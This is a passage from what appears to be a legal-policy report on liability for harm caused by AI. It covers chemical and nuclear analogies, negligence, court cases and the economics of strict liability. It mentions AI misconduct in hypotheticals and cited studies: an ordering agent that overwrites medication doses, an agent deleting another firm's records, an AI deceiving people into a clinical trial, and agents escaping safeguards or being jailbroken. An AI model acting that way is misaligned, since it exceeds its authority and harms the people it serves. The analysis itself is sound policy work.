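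Operators cannot avoid the rules by keeping smaller amounts of several substances. For substances with the same type of hazard, they divide each quantity by its lower-tier threshold and add the results. If the sum is at least 1, the lower-tier rules apply. A site with 6 tonnes of chlorine and 30 tonnes of ammonia is below both thresholds, but the rules still apply because 6/10 + 30/50 = 1.2. An AI law could use a similar sum for a company that runs several models, each just under a threshold.

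The table sets the directive's main features beside possible equivalents for AI.

| Feature | Chemical sites | AI equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Tonnes of listed substances | Training compute or dangerous capabilities |
| Safety report | Upper-tier operators show the authority how they would prevent and limit major accidents | A safety case, which is a reasoned argument with evidence that a system is safe enough for a stated use |
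| Emergency plans | Upper-tier operators plan for the site and public authorities for the surrounding area, with tests at least every three years | Plans to withdraw a model, warn its users and reverse its changes |
| Inspections | Normally every year for the upper tier and every three years for the lower | Visits by government inspectors who can test models and examine records |

Compute is a weaker measure of danger than tonnes of a hazardous chemical. The amount of chlorine on a site limits how much gas can escape, but developers keep finding ways to build equally capable models with less compute. Tests of what a model can do measure the danger more directly, but they may miss something. It makes sense to use both. A developer knows before training starts whether a model will pass a compute threshold, and a regulator could then require capability tests and set further duties based on the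 results.

The safety report would be the biggest change for developers, since the American state laws do not require approval before release. Under Seveso III, the authority examines the report and must stop a site from operating if its safety measures are seriously deficient. METR's review of Anthropic suggests that no developer could yet write a fully convincing safety case about misalignment in a very capable model, so a regulator applying the chemical standard strictly might have to block the release of such a model. Narrower safety cases are more practical now. For example, the integrator could show that its agent cannot write to the dose field, whatever the model outputs.

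Chemical operators must review their safety reports at least every five years, and sooner if they make significant changes. Five years would be too long for AI, whose abilities change within months, so developers would need to update their safety cases for every major release.

Even strict prevention rules do not remove the need for compensation. The AZF fertiliser factory in Toulouse was subject to an earlier version of the Seveso III directive when it exploded in 2001, killing 31 people. Seveso III does not create a compensation fund or require insurance, so victims have to rely on national law.

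### A criminal offence modelled on pollution

*The AI Criminal Mastermind* proposes borrowing another idea from chemical law. In Britain, a company can commit an offence by letting chemicals escape into water or air, even if nobody intended the escape or was careless. A similar offence would apply to developers whose agents escaped their control or safeguards and created risks for society as a whole. Prosecutors would not have to prove a guilty state of mind in a large company where no individual foresaw the harm.

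The paper acknowledges the objection that users still "jailbreak" models, or get round their safeguards, despite more than twenty years of research into such attacks. A developer could therefore commit the offence even after taking every precaution it knew.

The House of Lords rejected a similar complaint in a pollution case, *Empress Car Co v National Rivers Authority* (1998). An unknown person had opened an unlocked tap on a company's diesel tank, and the fuel ran into a river. The court upheld the company's conviction for causing the pollution because interference of that kind is an ordinary fact of life, though an extraordinary act might have excused the company. Jailbreaks are now ordinary, so on this reasoning a developer could not blame the user for a common one.

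A company can lock a diesel tank, but nobody has a dependable way to stop people misusing a general-purpose model. Fining the company would be reasonable, since it chose to release the model, but imprisoning an engineer without proof of fault would be unfair. The offence would also have to specify which risks count, because people need to know in advance what conduct is criminal, and "systemic risk" is much vaguer than diesel in a river. Victims would still need insurance or a fund to compensate them.

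### How far is a model like a plant?

*Catastrophic Liability* (2025) calls nuclear energy the most direct parallel to frontier AI among the industries it examines, but says the sources and likelihood of AI catastrophes can seem less clear. The differences between the two industries affect almost every part of the regime.

A reactor stays on one site with one licensed operator, whereas a model can run in many data centres, or anywhere once its developer publishes the weights. The comparison still works fairly well for a model that customers reach only through the developer's servers, because the developer can monitor its use and switch it off. Nobody can recall published weights in an emergency, so the regulator would have to examine the model before publication. The law would also have to specify how long the original developer remained responsible for altered copies.

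Nuclear damage is also easier to define than harm from AI. Price-Anderson covers harm from radioactive material, which scientists can usually detect and trace. Tran expects disputes over what counts as an "AI incident". The ordering agent's mistake might count because a model chose to overwrite the doses, or it might be an ordinary software accident that merely involved a model. A statute could reduce the uncertainty by listing kinds of harm, as Arnold suggests for strict liability.

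Insurers have decades of accident records for setting nuclear premiums and almost none for AI, but commercial nuclear power had almost no record in 1957 either. Private insurers then offered about $60 million of cover (more than $600 million in today's money), and the federal government promised another $500 million. Congress later replaced the federal layer with the industry pool for large reactors. An AI scheme could start in the same way and reduce the state's share as insurers learned more.

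Deciding who should be the single responsible party is harder. Nuclear operators are large companies that control their plants, whereas many businesses that build or use AI products are small. Naming the frontier developer would place liability on a company that can pay, but it could leave the integrator with no reason to lock the dose field. After the victims have been paid, the developer should therefore be able to recover money from an integrator whose carelessness contributed to the harm.

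Radiation crosses borders too, and governments have only partly dealt with the problem. Under the Paris Convention, which covers much of western Europe, the operator provides at least €700 million of cover for each accident, the country where the plant is provides €500 million and all the member states together provide €300 million. The separate Vienna Convention covers other countries. Until the late 1980s, people in a Vienna country had no automatic claim under the Paris rules for an accident in a Paris country. China belongs to neither convention. Tran thinks rivalry between the United States and China would make an AI treaty even harder to negotiate.

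However, a country could act without waiting for a treaty by requiring any developer that sells access to a frontier model there to hold local insurance and join the national pool. This would protect its residents against harm from those developers' models, but not from a foreign model that someone downloads for free.

### Does a cap subsidise the industry?

Critics of Price-Anderson call the cap an unjustified subsidy because nuclear companies do not have to insure against the full cost of the worst accidents. Nor would AI companies under the scheme above. If the $30 billion disaster had a 1-in-1,000 chance of happening each year, its expected cost would be $30 million a year. The industry would bear $11 million of that, and taxpayers or victims would bear the other $19 million.

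Supporters reply that the Act assures victims of money that ordinary lawsuits might not provide, or might provide more slowly. Trout and colleagues add that the scheme has earned the American government a modest profit. That profit is weak evidence against a subsidy, because the cap's main cost would arise only after a very large accident, which the United States has not had. Trout and colleagues also report evidence that America's terrorism insurance programme, which they regard as a straight subsidy, has encouraged risk-taking.

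The benefits supporters describe come mostly from compulsory insurance and the pool, neither of which requires a cap. Germany and Japan require nuclear operators to hold insurance or other financial security but do not cap their liability. If the AI developer had another $12 billion after paying its contribution, removing the cap would reduce the unpaid loss from $19 billion to $7 billion. Although Japan has no cap, its government still had to provide financial help after Fukushima, where the damage has exceeded $90 billion.

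The best argument for a liability cap is that a valuable industry might not exist without one. That was plausible for nuclear power in 1957. Trout and colleagues cite projections that technology companies will spend about $400 billion a year on AI infrastructure, and these companies are already investing without a cap. Introducing one now would give AI developers protection they have not needed in order to invest.

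## Relying on negligence law, and whether fault can be proved

A compensation scheme like the one for nuclear plants needs a statute, a regulator and an insurance pool. Defenders of ordinary negligence law think courts can handle AI accidents without any of these. The pharmacy patients would sue the firms they believed were careless, and a judge or jury would decide what each firm should have done.

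### The case for existing law

Common-law courts have adapted to new products before. In *MacPherson v. Buick* (1916), New York's highest court let a driver sue a car manufacturer over a defective wheel, even though he had bought the car from a dealer and had no contract with the manufacturer. The court did this without a statute about cars. The same principle lets the pharmacy patients sue an integrator they have never dealt with. According to A&O Shearman's *AI liability no regulation no caselaw no problem for English law*, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce expects English courts to extend existing rules to AI by analogy with earlier cases.

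*Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) makes the broadest argument for leaving the law alone. It traces a cycle from the printing press to ChatGPT in which people marvel at a new technology, then fear it, then legislate. Dickinson argues that legislators know too little about where a technology is heading to write good rules for it, that the largest companies have the most influence over the result, and that regulations fall out of date because they take so long to change. In Dickinson's view, general rules about fraud, contracts and injuries avoid these problems because they do not depend on any particular technology.

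Recent AI laws give this argument some support. OpenAI and Anthropic both backed Illinois's frontier law, and a threshold of 10^26 computing operations may be outdated in a few years. But Dickinson's argument is against statutes written for AI, and it does not show that negligence is the best general rule. Judges also created strict liability for blasting, and they could extend it to AI without a new statute.

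Another argument for negligence law is that it does not punish careful firms. An integrator that had taken every reasonable precaution would owe nothing, even if the agent had still changed a dose. AEI's *The Risks of AI-Specific Liability Regimes* argues that firms should answer for discrimination, fraud or negligence whether a person or a machine caused it, but should not face extra legal risk merely for using AI. The principle is reasonable, but current law does not quite follow it, because the pharmacy chain is vicariously liable for a careless clerk but not for an agent. To treat the two alike, the law would have to hold the chain liable for its agent as it does for its clerk.

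Victims can also insure themselves. Suppose $1.2 million of each patient's $2 million loss is medical costs, and a health insurer covers them. The insurer pays regardless of fault and can often sue the careless firm to get its money back. It has better lawyers than most patients and may see the same mistake in many claims. But health insurance doesn't cover the other $800,000, which is for lost earnings and suffering. Disability insurance may replace some of the earnings, but hardly anyone has cover for suffering, and some people have no health insurance either. The integrator also has no financial reason to lock the dose field if nobody sues it.

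The firms' own insurance may already cover some of these claims. Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, predict that worries about insuring AI liability will prove exaggerated or unwarranted. They rely partly on "silent" cover, meaning existing policies that neither mention nor exclude AI. They also expect specialised policies to grow as cyber insurance did when it became a $16.6 billion business in the United States. The exclusions that insurers have filed since January 2026 weaken the case for relying on existing policies, though they may also push firms to buy specialised ones.

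### The cost-benefit test of care

Negligence law does not demand every possible precaution. AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* lists factors that courts consider, including how foreseeable the risk was, how serious the harm could be and how burdensome the safeguards would have been. Judge Learned Hand turned these into a formula in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose while nobody was aboard to look after it. A firm is careless if it leaves out a precaution that costs less than the probability of the harm multiplied by its size:

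B < P × L

B is the cost of the precaution, P the probability and L the loss. When a precaution only reduces the probability, P is the reduction. The table applies the test to the pharmacy case, assuming that each pharmacy chain has a 1% chance of the $40 million accident each year and that all costs are annual.

| Precaution | Cost | Expected harm prevented | Does the firm owe it? |
|---|---|---|---|
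| The integrator locks the dose field, which removes the risk | $100,000 | $400,000 | Yes |
| The chain has a pharmacist check changed doses, which prevents 90% of accidents | $300,000 | $360,000 | Yes, if the field is unlocked |
| The chain adds a second pharmacist, who prevents 90% of the remaining accidents | $300,000 | $36,000 | No |
| The developer improves its training, which halves the risk at 1,000 chains | $5 million | $200 million | Yes |

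With one pharmacist checking, an accident still has a 0.1% chance of happening each year. If it happens despite a careful check, the chain has met its duty without hiring a second pharmacist, so under this test it owes the patients nothing. They must find another firm that was careless or bear the loss themselves.

The developer's duty depends on counting everyone the precaution would protect. Better training would cost $5 million but prevent only $200,000 in expected harm at a single chain. The patients would therefore need evidence about hundreds of pharmacies that have nothing to do with their injuries.

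They would also have to argue about the probability. The integrator has a duty to add the lock only if the annual chance of an accident is above 0.25%, or one in 400, because at that chance the expected annual harm from a $40 million accident equals the lock's $100,000 cost. An integrator that reasonably believed the chance was one in 1,000 could leave the field open without being careless. Judges usually ask juries what a reasonable firm would have done, so juries seldom do this arithmetic, but lawyers on both sides will argue about the same quantities.

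### Proving carelessness without explaining the model

Abraham and Sharkey argue in *Untangling AI Liability* that the "black box" problem, the difficulty of explaining why a model acted as it did, is often a less serious obstacle to proving fault than it looks. Negligence depends on whether a firm's conduct was objectively reasonable, so a court does not need to reconstruct the machine's decision. Even if nobody can explain why the model overwrote the doses, the pharmacy patients can prove that a reasonable integrator would have locked the dose field.

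Abraham and Sharkey's argument works well for precautions outside the model. It is less helpful against the developer, because a court cannot judge whether the training was reasonable without learning what other training was possible and what it would have achieved. They also do not want to rely on negligence alone, and expect different uses of AI to need different rules, including product liability, strict liability and special legislation.

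An older doctrine, *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"), sometimes lets a court infer carelessness from the accident itself. In *Byrne v Boadle* (1863), a barrel of flour fell from a merchant's warehouse onto a passer-by, who did not have to prove what had gone wrong inside. The doctrine traditionally requires that the defendant controlled whatever caused the injury, which is hard to show when three firms shared control. California's Supreme Court relaxed that requirement in *Ybarra v. Spangard* (1944), where a patient woke from an appendix operation with an injured shoulder. The court let him require all the doctors and nurses involved to explain their conduct. The pharmacy patients could ask a court to require the same of the three firms, but courts have rarely extended *Ybarra* to defendants who were not working together around an unconscious patient.

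A 2025 case in Georgia shows how a claim can fail on this point. ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that the radio host Mark Walters was accused of embezzlement, and Walters sued OpenAI for defamation. The court ruled for OpenAI without a trial, partly because Walters had no evidence of what a reasonable company would have done differently. It also refused to treat ChatGPT's ability to make mistakes as proof of negligence in itself, since that would amount to strict liability. Walters's case was unusually weak because the journalist did not believe the false statement, and a trial court's decision does not bind other courts. But if the pharmacy patients sued the developer, they would also have to show what specific precaution it should have taken.

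### Getting the logs

The patients' best evidence is in the firms' records. American courts give plaintiffs broad rights to see relevant documents, but normally only after they have described a plausible claim. A label that does not match the prescription is probably enough to support a claim against the chain. For a claim against the developer, the patients would need some reason to think that its model had behaved badly, which they may not have until they see the logs.

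The logs may also be gone before anyone asks for them, for example if the integrator deletes them after 30 days and the patients discover the cause of their illness after 60. A firm must preserve relevant records once it expects a lawsuit, but the integrator had no reason to expect one when it deleted the logs. Even if a firm carelessly loses electronic records after that duty begins, a federal court can tell the jury to presume they were unfavorable to the firm only if the firm intended to deprive the other side of the evidence. Yao's proposed logging duty would help here, and negligence could remain the test of liability.

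The cost of expert evidence is another obstacle to proving fault. If evidence about the model costs $500,000, a patient who lost $50,000 cannot justify paying for it, however careless the developer was, though 20 patients with combined losses of $40 million could. The European Union's new presumptions of defect and causation address this problem more directly than American negligence law does.

### Behaviour nobody expected

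A firm can be careless only about risks it knew or should have known about, so the probability in Hand's formula is the one a reasonable firm would have estimated before the accident. The result depends on how broadly the court describes the danger, as in *Hughes v Lord Advocate*.

The rule can also discourage firms from looking for risks. A developer that tests its model and finds that it alters medical records has created evidence against itself. Ramakrishnan calls tort liability "actively perverse" in certain respects, given how much society relies on frontier developers to discover the dangers of their own models, and concludes that independent experts or regulators need the power to investigate. Courts limit this incentive by judging a firm on what it *should* have known, so a developer cannot escape liability by refusing to test. But without test results, a court will find it much harder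 to decide what the developer should have known, because it must work out what a test would have revealed.

### Several causes, and a gap at 50%

Causation is not always hard to prove when several parties contributed to the harm. A lock, a pharmacist's check and a model that paused for confirmation might each have prevented the overwriting. If the patients can prove that each would probably have done so, all three omissions are causes of the accident, and a firm cannot escape liability by showing that another could also have prevented it.

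Causation is harder to prove when nobody can identify the firm whose product was involved. *Holding AI Accountable* (Lior, 2024) examines whether existing doctrines, including market share liability, can deal with AI. California's Supreme Court adopted that doctrine in 1980 for women harmed by a drug their mothers had taken decades earlier. Many companies had made identical versions, so each defendant paid according to its share of the market unless it could prove that it had not made the drug the plaintiff's mother took. This might help if the agent could have used any of several developers' models and no log showed which. But AI models are not interchangeable as those pills were, and many courts have rejected the doctrine even for drugs.

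The patients' claim against the developer has a deeper problem, which is proving causation. Better training clearly passes the cost-benefit test, but it would only halve the risk. Without other evidence about this particular accident, the chance that better training would have prevented it is 50%, and the patients must prove that the chance was more than 50%. Victims at all 1,000 chains could fail in the same way, and the developer would never pay damages for omitting a precaution it plainly should have taken. If the training would have removed 60% of the risk, every victim could recover full damages.

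Courts have sometimes relaxed this rule. Some American states compensate patients whose doctors reduced their chance of recovery, and English courts have eased the causation test for workers with asbestos-related cancer. But courts treat both as exceptions and might not make one for the patients in this case. Replaying the backlog with a retrained model could also provide better evidence, since that model might stop before changing a dose in 19 of 20 trials on these orders.

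### "The AI acted on its own"

Some firms have tried to blame the AI itself. In a 2024 Canadian case, Air Canada refused to honour a discount that its chatbot had promised a passenger. Schneier recounts the airline's argument that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia rejected this argument without needing an AI statute. It found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and awarded the passenger a few hundred dollars.

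A California law, AB 316, nevertheless rules out the defence that the AI acted autonomously. It still lets a firm present evidence about causation, whether the harm was foreseeable, and how much others were at fault.

Under AB 316, the integrator in the pharmacy case could not argue to a California jury that the model overwrote the doses on its own and that nobody else was responsible. But it could use much the same facts to argue that no reasonable firm would have predicted the overwriting. The law therefore bars an argument that was already weak, and the patients must still prove fault in the usual way. It does help by removing a distraction from settlement talks and trials.

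### Google's AI summaries in Germany

On 28 May 2026, the Munich regional court ordered Google to stop repeating false claims about two related publishing companies (LG München I, 2026). Google's AI summaries had linked them to fraud and "subscription traps". PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* reports that the source cited first in both summaries did not mention the publishers. The publishers complained on 2 February, but a search eight days later still produced similar text.

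German courts normally hold a search engine responsible for other people's content only after someone has told it about an obvious violation. The Munich court instead treated the summaries as Google's own statements, for three reasons:

- the AI summarised and organised the results in its own words;
- it made claims that appeared in none of the linked sources;
- the publishers could not sue the source websites for statements those websites had never made.

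Google argued that informed users know they should check AI answers. The court replied that a speaker remains liable for a false statement even if the reader could have looked it up. Google also had the burden of proof for most of the damaging factual statements, and it could not show that they were true. Each further violation could cost it up to €250,000. The publishers lost on two of their claims, and Google had to pay 80% of the court costs.

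The order is preliminary. The Decoder's *Google appeals ruling that made it directly liable* reports that Google planned to appeal and described the case as one of "specific and narrow errors". Google is likely to cite a Berlin ruling from 1 June, in which a perfume brand failed to stop AI summaries recommending cheaper imitations. SKW Schwarz's *When AI Answers Are No Longer Privileged* (2026) explains that the Berlin case concerned trade marks and that the summaries had largely repeated the ordinary search results, so the two decisions do not necessarily conflict.

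Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, sees the Munich decision as part of a trend. A Hamburg court had applied similar reasoning to a chatbot's fabrication in September 2025. The same month, a Frankfurt court accepted in principle that Google could be liable for a false summary, but dismissed the claim because the summary was not false. A court in Hamm followed in May 2026 and allowed an appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice, which may settle the matter nationwide.

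These rulings are strong evidence that courts can decide who answers for an AI system's words without new legislation, but much weaker evidence that victims can prove carelessness. A German court can order a company to stop an unlawful interference without finding it at fault, whereas damages generally require intent or negligence. The Munich publishers obtained an order but no damages. They also had screenshots of what the AI had written, while the pharmacy patients would have to obtain the chain's records.

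### The chatbot suicide suits

In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, which runs the companion-chatbot service Character.AI, after her 14-year-old son took his own life. She argued that the app was defectively designed and lacked adequate warnings, and that the company had been negligent. She also sued Google over its alleged part in developing the technology. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of the claims proceed. The judge treated the app as a product for the claims about its design, and was not prepared at that stage to treat the chatbot's output as constitutionally protected speech. Google remained a defendant as the alleged maker of a component.

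In January 2026 the companies agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families on undisclosed terms. No jury considered her case, and no appeal court will review the judge's ruling.

The parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued OpenAI over his death in a California state court in August 2025, claiming defective design, failure to warn and negligence. They had found his conversations with ChatGPT on his phone, and their complaint alleged that OpenAI's systems had flagged 377 of his messages for content about self-harm. In November 2025, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused his death. It said the chatbot had urged him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had broken the company's terms of use. Plaintiffs filed seven more suits against OpenAI that month, four of them over suicides.

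In these cases the families already have much of the evidence about what the chatbot did, and causation is harder to prove. A suicide usually has several causes, and American courts have traditionally, with some exceptions, treated it as the person's own act, which breaks the link to anyone else's carelessness. For the pharmacy patients, causation is easier to prove because a doctor can readily trace an injury to an overdose, but the firms hold the logs. The settlements suggest that Character Technologies and Google saw a real risk in going to trial. They do not show that the families would have won, or could have won on negligence without the product liability claims.

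### The Tesla verdict

In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami held Tesla partly responsible for a 2019 crash in Florida. George McGee was using Tesla's Autopilot driver-assistance system when he dropped his phone and reached down for it. His car ran through a junction and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring Dillon Angulo. The claims that reached the jury were for defective design and failure to warn. Tesla blamed McGee, who had been pressing the accelerator and had taken his eyes off the road.

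The jury assigned 67% of the responsibility to McGee and 33% to Tesla. It put the victims' losses at $129 million, so Tesla's share was about $43 million. It also awarded $200 million in punitive damages. Florida has largely abolished joint and several liability, so the victims could not collect McGee's share from Tesla. McGee had settled with them separately. In February 2026 the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. Tesla had already said it would appeal.

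Access to data was a major issue because Tesla had said it could not find important records from the crash. A specialist working for the victims recovered data from the car's computer showing that the car had sent the records to Tesla shortly after the collision. Tesla denied hiding them deliberately. The victims obtained the evidence only because the car had survived and they could afford a specialist. If an ordering agent caused harm, there would be no wreck to examine.

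The verdict shows that a jury can divide responsibility between a careless user and the maker of an automated system, even when the user admits his mistake. It does not establish how often victims win. Two California juries had cleared Tesla in Autopilot cases in 2023, and the few crashes that lead to a verdict are unusual.

It also took more than six years to get from the crash to the verdict. Fathom objects that litigation sets the standard of care only after people have been injured, and that judges and juries who are not experts decide what the standard is. Fathom promotes a rival system of independent verification, but the delay is a real weakness. A ruling in 2032 on how a developer should have trained a model in 2026 would give developers very little guidance on the models they were building by then.

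### How mock jurors divided the blame

A law like AB 316 can stop a firm from blaming its AI, but jurors may still think the AI was at fault. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (November 2026), Nguyen, Xu and colleagues tested where that blame goes. They recruited 199 American adults online, all with at least a bachelor's degree, and trained them to recognise legally relevant fault. Each participant judged two of four invented accidents, which gave 398 sets of answers. Every accident cost the victim $100,000.

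| Accident | What happened | Answers that blamed the AI itself |
|---|---|---|
| Fake kidnapping | A scammer used a fan's cloned recording of an influencer's voice, which the AI may or may not have made | 15.6% |
| Weight-loss plan | A man with a kidney condition ignored the AI's warning and followed a friend's advice to fast | 9.5% |
| Leaked manuscript | An editor uploaded a friend's unpublished novel, and the AI later reproduced parts of it for strangers | 39.6% |
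| Data loss | An agent told to fix one firm's slow website deleted another firm's records from their shared server | 37.1% |

Participants first divided 100% of the fault among the victim, the user, the AI and the company that had developed and supplied it. They divided it again after learning that an AI system cannot legally be at fault. In the final round, they learned how their percentages would affect compensation, and a calculator showed the result as they typed.

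In the first round, 36% of participants who passed the attention checks blamed the AI in at least one accident. They were at most slightly more likely than the others to see everyday AI systems as having minds. When they could no longer blame the AI, many did not shift its whole share of the blame to the company. In 73% of the 97 sets of answers that had blamed the AI, at least part of that share went to the victim or the user.

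That figure makes the shift look larger than it was. Suppose a participant first gives the victim 10%, the company 40%, the user 35% and the AI 15%. Three participants gave exactly these answers for the leaked manuscript, and then went in different directions:

| Participant's second answer | Victim | Company | User |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company takes the AI's whole share | 10% | 55% | 35% |
| Everyone's share rises in proportion | 12% | 47% | 41% |
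| Blame moves towards the victim and user | 25% | 30% | 45% |

The 73% includes people who increased everyone's blame proportionally, like the second participant. Nguyen and colleagues found that in 27% of cases, participants gave the victim or user more than a proportional increase. In 14% of cases this extra blame fell on the victim, alone or together with the user. The study had no comparison group that answered twice with the AI still on the list, so some of the change may come from answering the question again.

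The final round tested rules under which a small change in fault can greatly change the payout. In a few American states, a victim who is even 1% at fault recovers nothing. In others, the bar applies at 50%, so a victim with a $100,000 loss receives $51,000 at 49% fault and nothing at 50%. Two other rules made the company liable for the user's share too, either at any level of fault or only from 51%. A comparison group learned about ordinary proportional rules instead.

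Few participants changed their findings enough to cross one of these lines. Such changes appeared in 10 of 258 sets of answers under the special rules (3.9%) and 3 of 131 in the comparison group (2.3%). Nine of the ten changes under the special rules helped the victim. One participant lowered the victim's fault from 50% to 49% while giving almost the same explanation as before, and another cut it from 20% to zero after deciding that the victim could not have foreseen the harm. The tenth change raised the victim's share from 33% to 50%, which reduced the award to zero. None of the participants who gave reasons mentioned the money.

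No single rule had a statistically significant effect. Together, the four rules raised the share of findings on the victim's side of the threshold by an estimated 3.9 percentage points, with a plausible range of 0.3 to 7.6. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that jurors are unlikely to invent fault just to get a victim paid. The evidence for that is fairly thin, because most participants would have had to change their minds a great deal to cross the threshold. Only 23% of the relevant answers started near it for the 1% rule, and 40% for the 50% rule.

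Real jurors also hear witnesses and lawyers and argue with one another for hours, whereas these participants each read a paragraph alone. Not all real jurors have degrees. The study is better evidence that people can shift blame away from a company than of how often this happens in court. It does not test whether victims can prove fault, because participants were given the facts.

Nguyen and colleagues recommend joint and several liability for companies and users that are careless with generative AI, in order to protect victims. This would not help when the blame moves to the victim alone. The pharmacy patients did nothing wrong, so the danger for them is that the blame moves to a firm that cannot pay. Suppose a jury wants to assign 20% of the fault to the AI, 40% to the integrator, 24% to the chain and 16% to the developer, and each firm owes only its own share. The patients collect $26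 million if the AI's 20% goes to the developer, $23.4 million if it goes to the chain, and only $18 million if it goes to the integrator, which built the agent and seems the natural firm to blame. Under joint and several liability, they would collect the full $40 million in each case if they could prove that the developer was at fault.

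## Whether stricter liability would make developers more careful, and what it would cost

Supporters of stricter liability want it to prevent accidents as well as compensate people like the pharmacy patients. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports the same argument from senators who want AI companies to answer for hacking by rogue agents. Economic theory gives some support to the idea that stricter liability prevents accidents, but the evidence is mixed and comes from other industries.

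### Care and the scale of an activity

In the standard economic model, negligence and strict liability make a firm equally careful. Under strict liability it pays for every accident, so it buys each precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents. Under negligence it buys the same precautions because a court would otherwise find it careless. *Liability for Accidents* (The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics, 2008) notes that this result requires courts to set the standard of care correctly, which generally means knowing how much each precaution reduces the risk.

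Suppose the developer pays for the better training that halves the risk at 1,000 pharmacy chains, but the dose fields stay unlocked. The remaining expected harm is still $200 million a year, or $200,000 per chain. The careful developer would owe none of this under negligence. Strict liability would make it owe the full amount, and it would probably add about $200,000 to each chain's annual bill. A chain that saves $500,000 a year by using the agent would pay the extra, but one that saves only $150,000 would go back to using clerks, which is the better outcome unless the clerks cause similar harm.

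Shavell's *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980) explains that someone who pays for every accident has to consider both how carefully to act and how much of the activity to do, which economists call the level of activity. Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, gives the example of a driver who runs someone over. A court asks whether the driver was speeding or texting, but not whether the trip was worth the risk. Weil expects courts to be equally unwilling to ask whether a developer should have released a model it poorly understood.

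The choice between strict liability and negligence matters more for frontier AI than for most products, because the best precaution may be to wait before releasing a model. Ramakrishnan thinks negligence law allows courts to weigh a model's risks against its benefits. If they did so routinely, strict liability would add much less. But a jury would have to estimate the whole value of a general-purpose model, which is far harder than deciding whether a pharmacy agent needed a lock.

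Li, Faure and Havu (2022), in *Liability Rules for AI-Related Harm*, recommend strict liability for developers, who know most about their systems and can usually reduce design risks most cheaply. Except for extremely dangerous uses, they would hold most businesses that use AI liable only for fault, because strict liability could discourage useful activity without preventing much harm. They would also limit developers' strict liability to risks that someone could have predicted with the best available knowledge. That limit is harder to defend for frontier models, because a developer that cannot guard against a particular danger nobody has thought of can still test for longer or release to fewer customers at first.

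### When the harm exceeds the firm's worth

Suppose a frontier model has a 0.1% chance each year of causing a $500 billion loss, and a precaution costing $100 million a year would halve that chance. The precaution would prevent $250 million in expected harm a year, so its benefit to society would exceed its cost. But under strict liability, a developer worth $50 billion can lose no more than that, so it would save only $25 million a year in expected liability and would decline the precaution. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) formally models this weakened incentive, which can affect large developers as well as small integrators.

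The table shows how much developers of different sizes would save each year by taking the precaution. Under negligence, the savings are calculated as if courts always notice when the precaution is missing. A developer buys the precaution if it saves more than $100 million.

| Developer's worth | Annual saving under strict liability | Annual saving under negligence |
|---|---|---|
| $50 billion | $25 million | $50 million |
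| $150 billion | $75 million | $150 million |
| $300 billion | $150 million | $300 million |
| $500 billion or more | $250 million | $500 million |

Under strict liability, the precaution pays only for a developer worth more than $200 billion. Under negligence the threshold falls to $100 billion, because a developer that takes the precaution owes nothing. Negligence would therefore produce more care among developers worth between $100 billion and $200 billion.

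That advantage depends on victims being able to prove fault. If they had only a 50% chance of proving that a careless developer had left out the precaution, the savings under negligence would halve and match those under strict liability. With a lower chance, strict liability would give the stronger incentive. The pharmacy patients' difficulty in proving how a model should have been trained suggests that the chance may often be low. *On the Judgment Proof Problem* also finds that neither rule always produces more care. In its model, negligence produces more care when precautions take only effort, and strict liability produces more when they cost money.

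The type of precaution matters too, as Dari Mattiacci (2003) points out. Suppose the $100 million would limit the catastrophe's damage to $250 billion, perhaps by paying for a faster way to shut the model down, instead of making the catastrophe less likely. Society would again save $250 million a year. The developer worth $50 billion would save nothing, because it would go bankrupt either way. Liability therefore gives judgment-proof firms especially little reason to plan for emergencies.

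*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* concludes that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could survive a sudden $20 billion liability, which it treats as the upper limit of commercial insurance, but that many start-ups probably could not. In 2025 investors valued OpenAI at $300 billion, xAI at $80 billion and Anthropic at about $60 billion. At those valuations, OpenAI would have bought the precaution under either rule, and the other two would have declined it under both. Frontier companies have grown quickly since then, so some may have outgrown the problem for a loss of this size.

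But a start-up's value consists largely of expected future profits, which a catastrophe could destroy even if nobody sued. The company therefore already has a reason to be careful, so liability adds less than the table suggests. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* concludes that other pressures are at least as important, including the race for market share and founders' overconfidence. It suggests that Sam Altman or Elon Musk probably wouldn't behave much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash for a major accident. This is only an intuition, but a developer that fears losing the race may well take a risk even when the expected losses exceed the expected gains.

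Smaller companies are more clearly exposed. Character.AI had filed for bankruptcy by October 2026, according to Kahn. Anyone with an unpaid claim against a bankrupt company has to compete with its other creditors.

Compulsory insurance helps only partly. If the $50 billion developer also carried $20 billion of cover, and its premium fully reflected its precautions, its saving would rise from $25 million to $35 million a year. According to Shavell (2005), *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, insurance tends to improve incentives when insurers can observe how careful a firm is, and weakens them when they cannot.

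### Weil's punitive damages for near misses

Weil proposes making developers pay for the risk of a catastrophe before one happens. When an AI system causes a smaller accident that could easily have been much worse, the court would add punitive damages for the uninsurable risk the developer took. Weil imagines an AI system that cannot honestly recruit enough people for a clinical trial, so it deceives or pressures people into joining. Some suffer serious side effects and sue. The developer would have to compensate them for their injuries and also pay punitive damages for the risk that a system that deceives people could have caused a disaster.

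Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* gives a formula for each plaintiff's punitive award:

S = N × (CP / CT) × (EP / EA)

N is the expected harm from catastrophes too large for anyone to compensate. CP is the plaintiff's loss, and CT is the total expected loss from accidents that courts can compensate. EP measures how much precautions against the plaintiff's injury would also reduce the catastrophic risk. If precautions that would halve the injury would also halve the catastrophic risk, EP is 1. If they would reduce that risk by only 10%, EP is 0.2. EA is the average of this measure over all accidents that courts can compensate.

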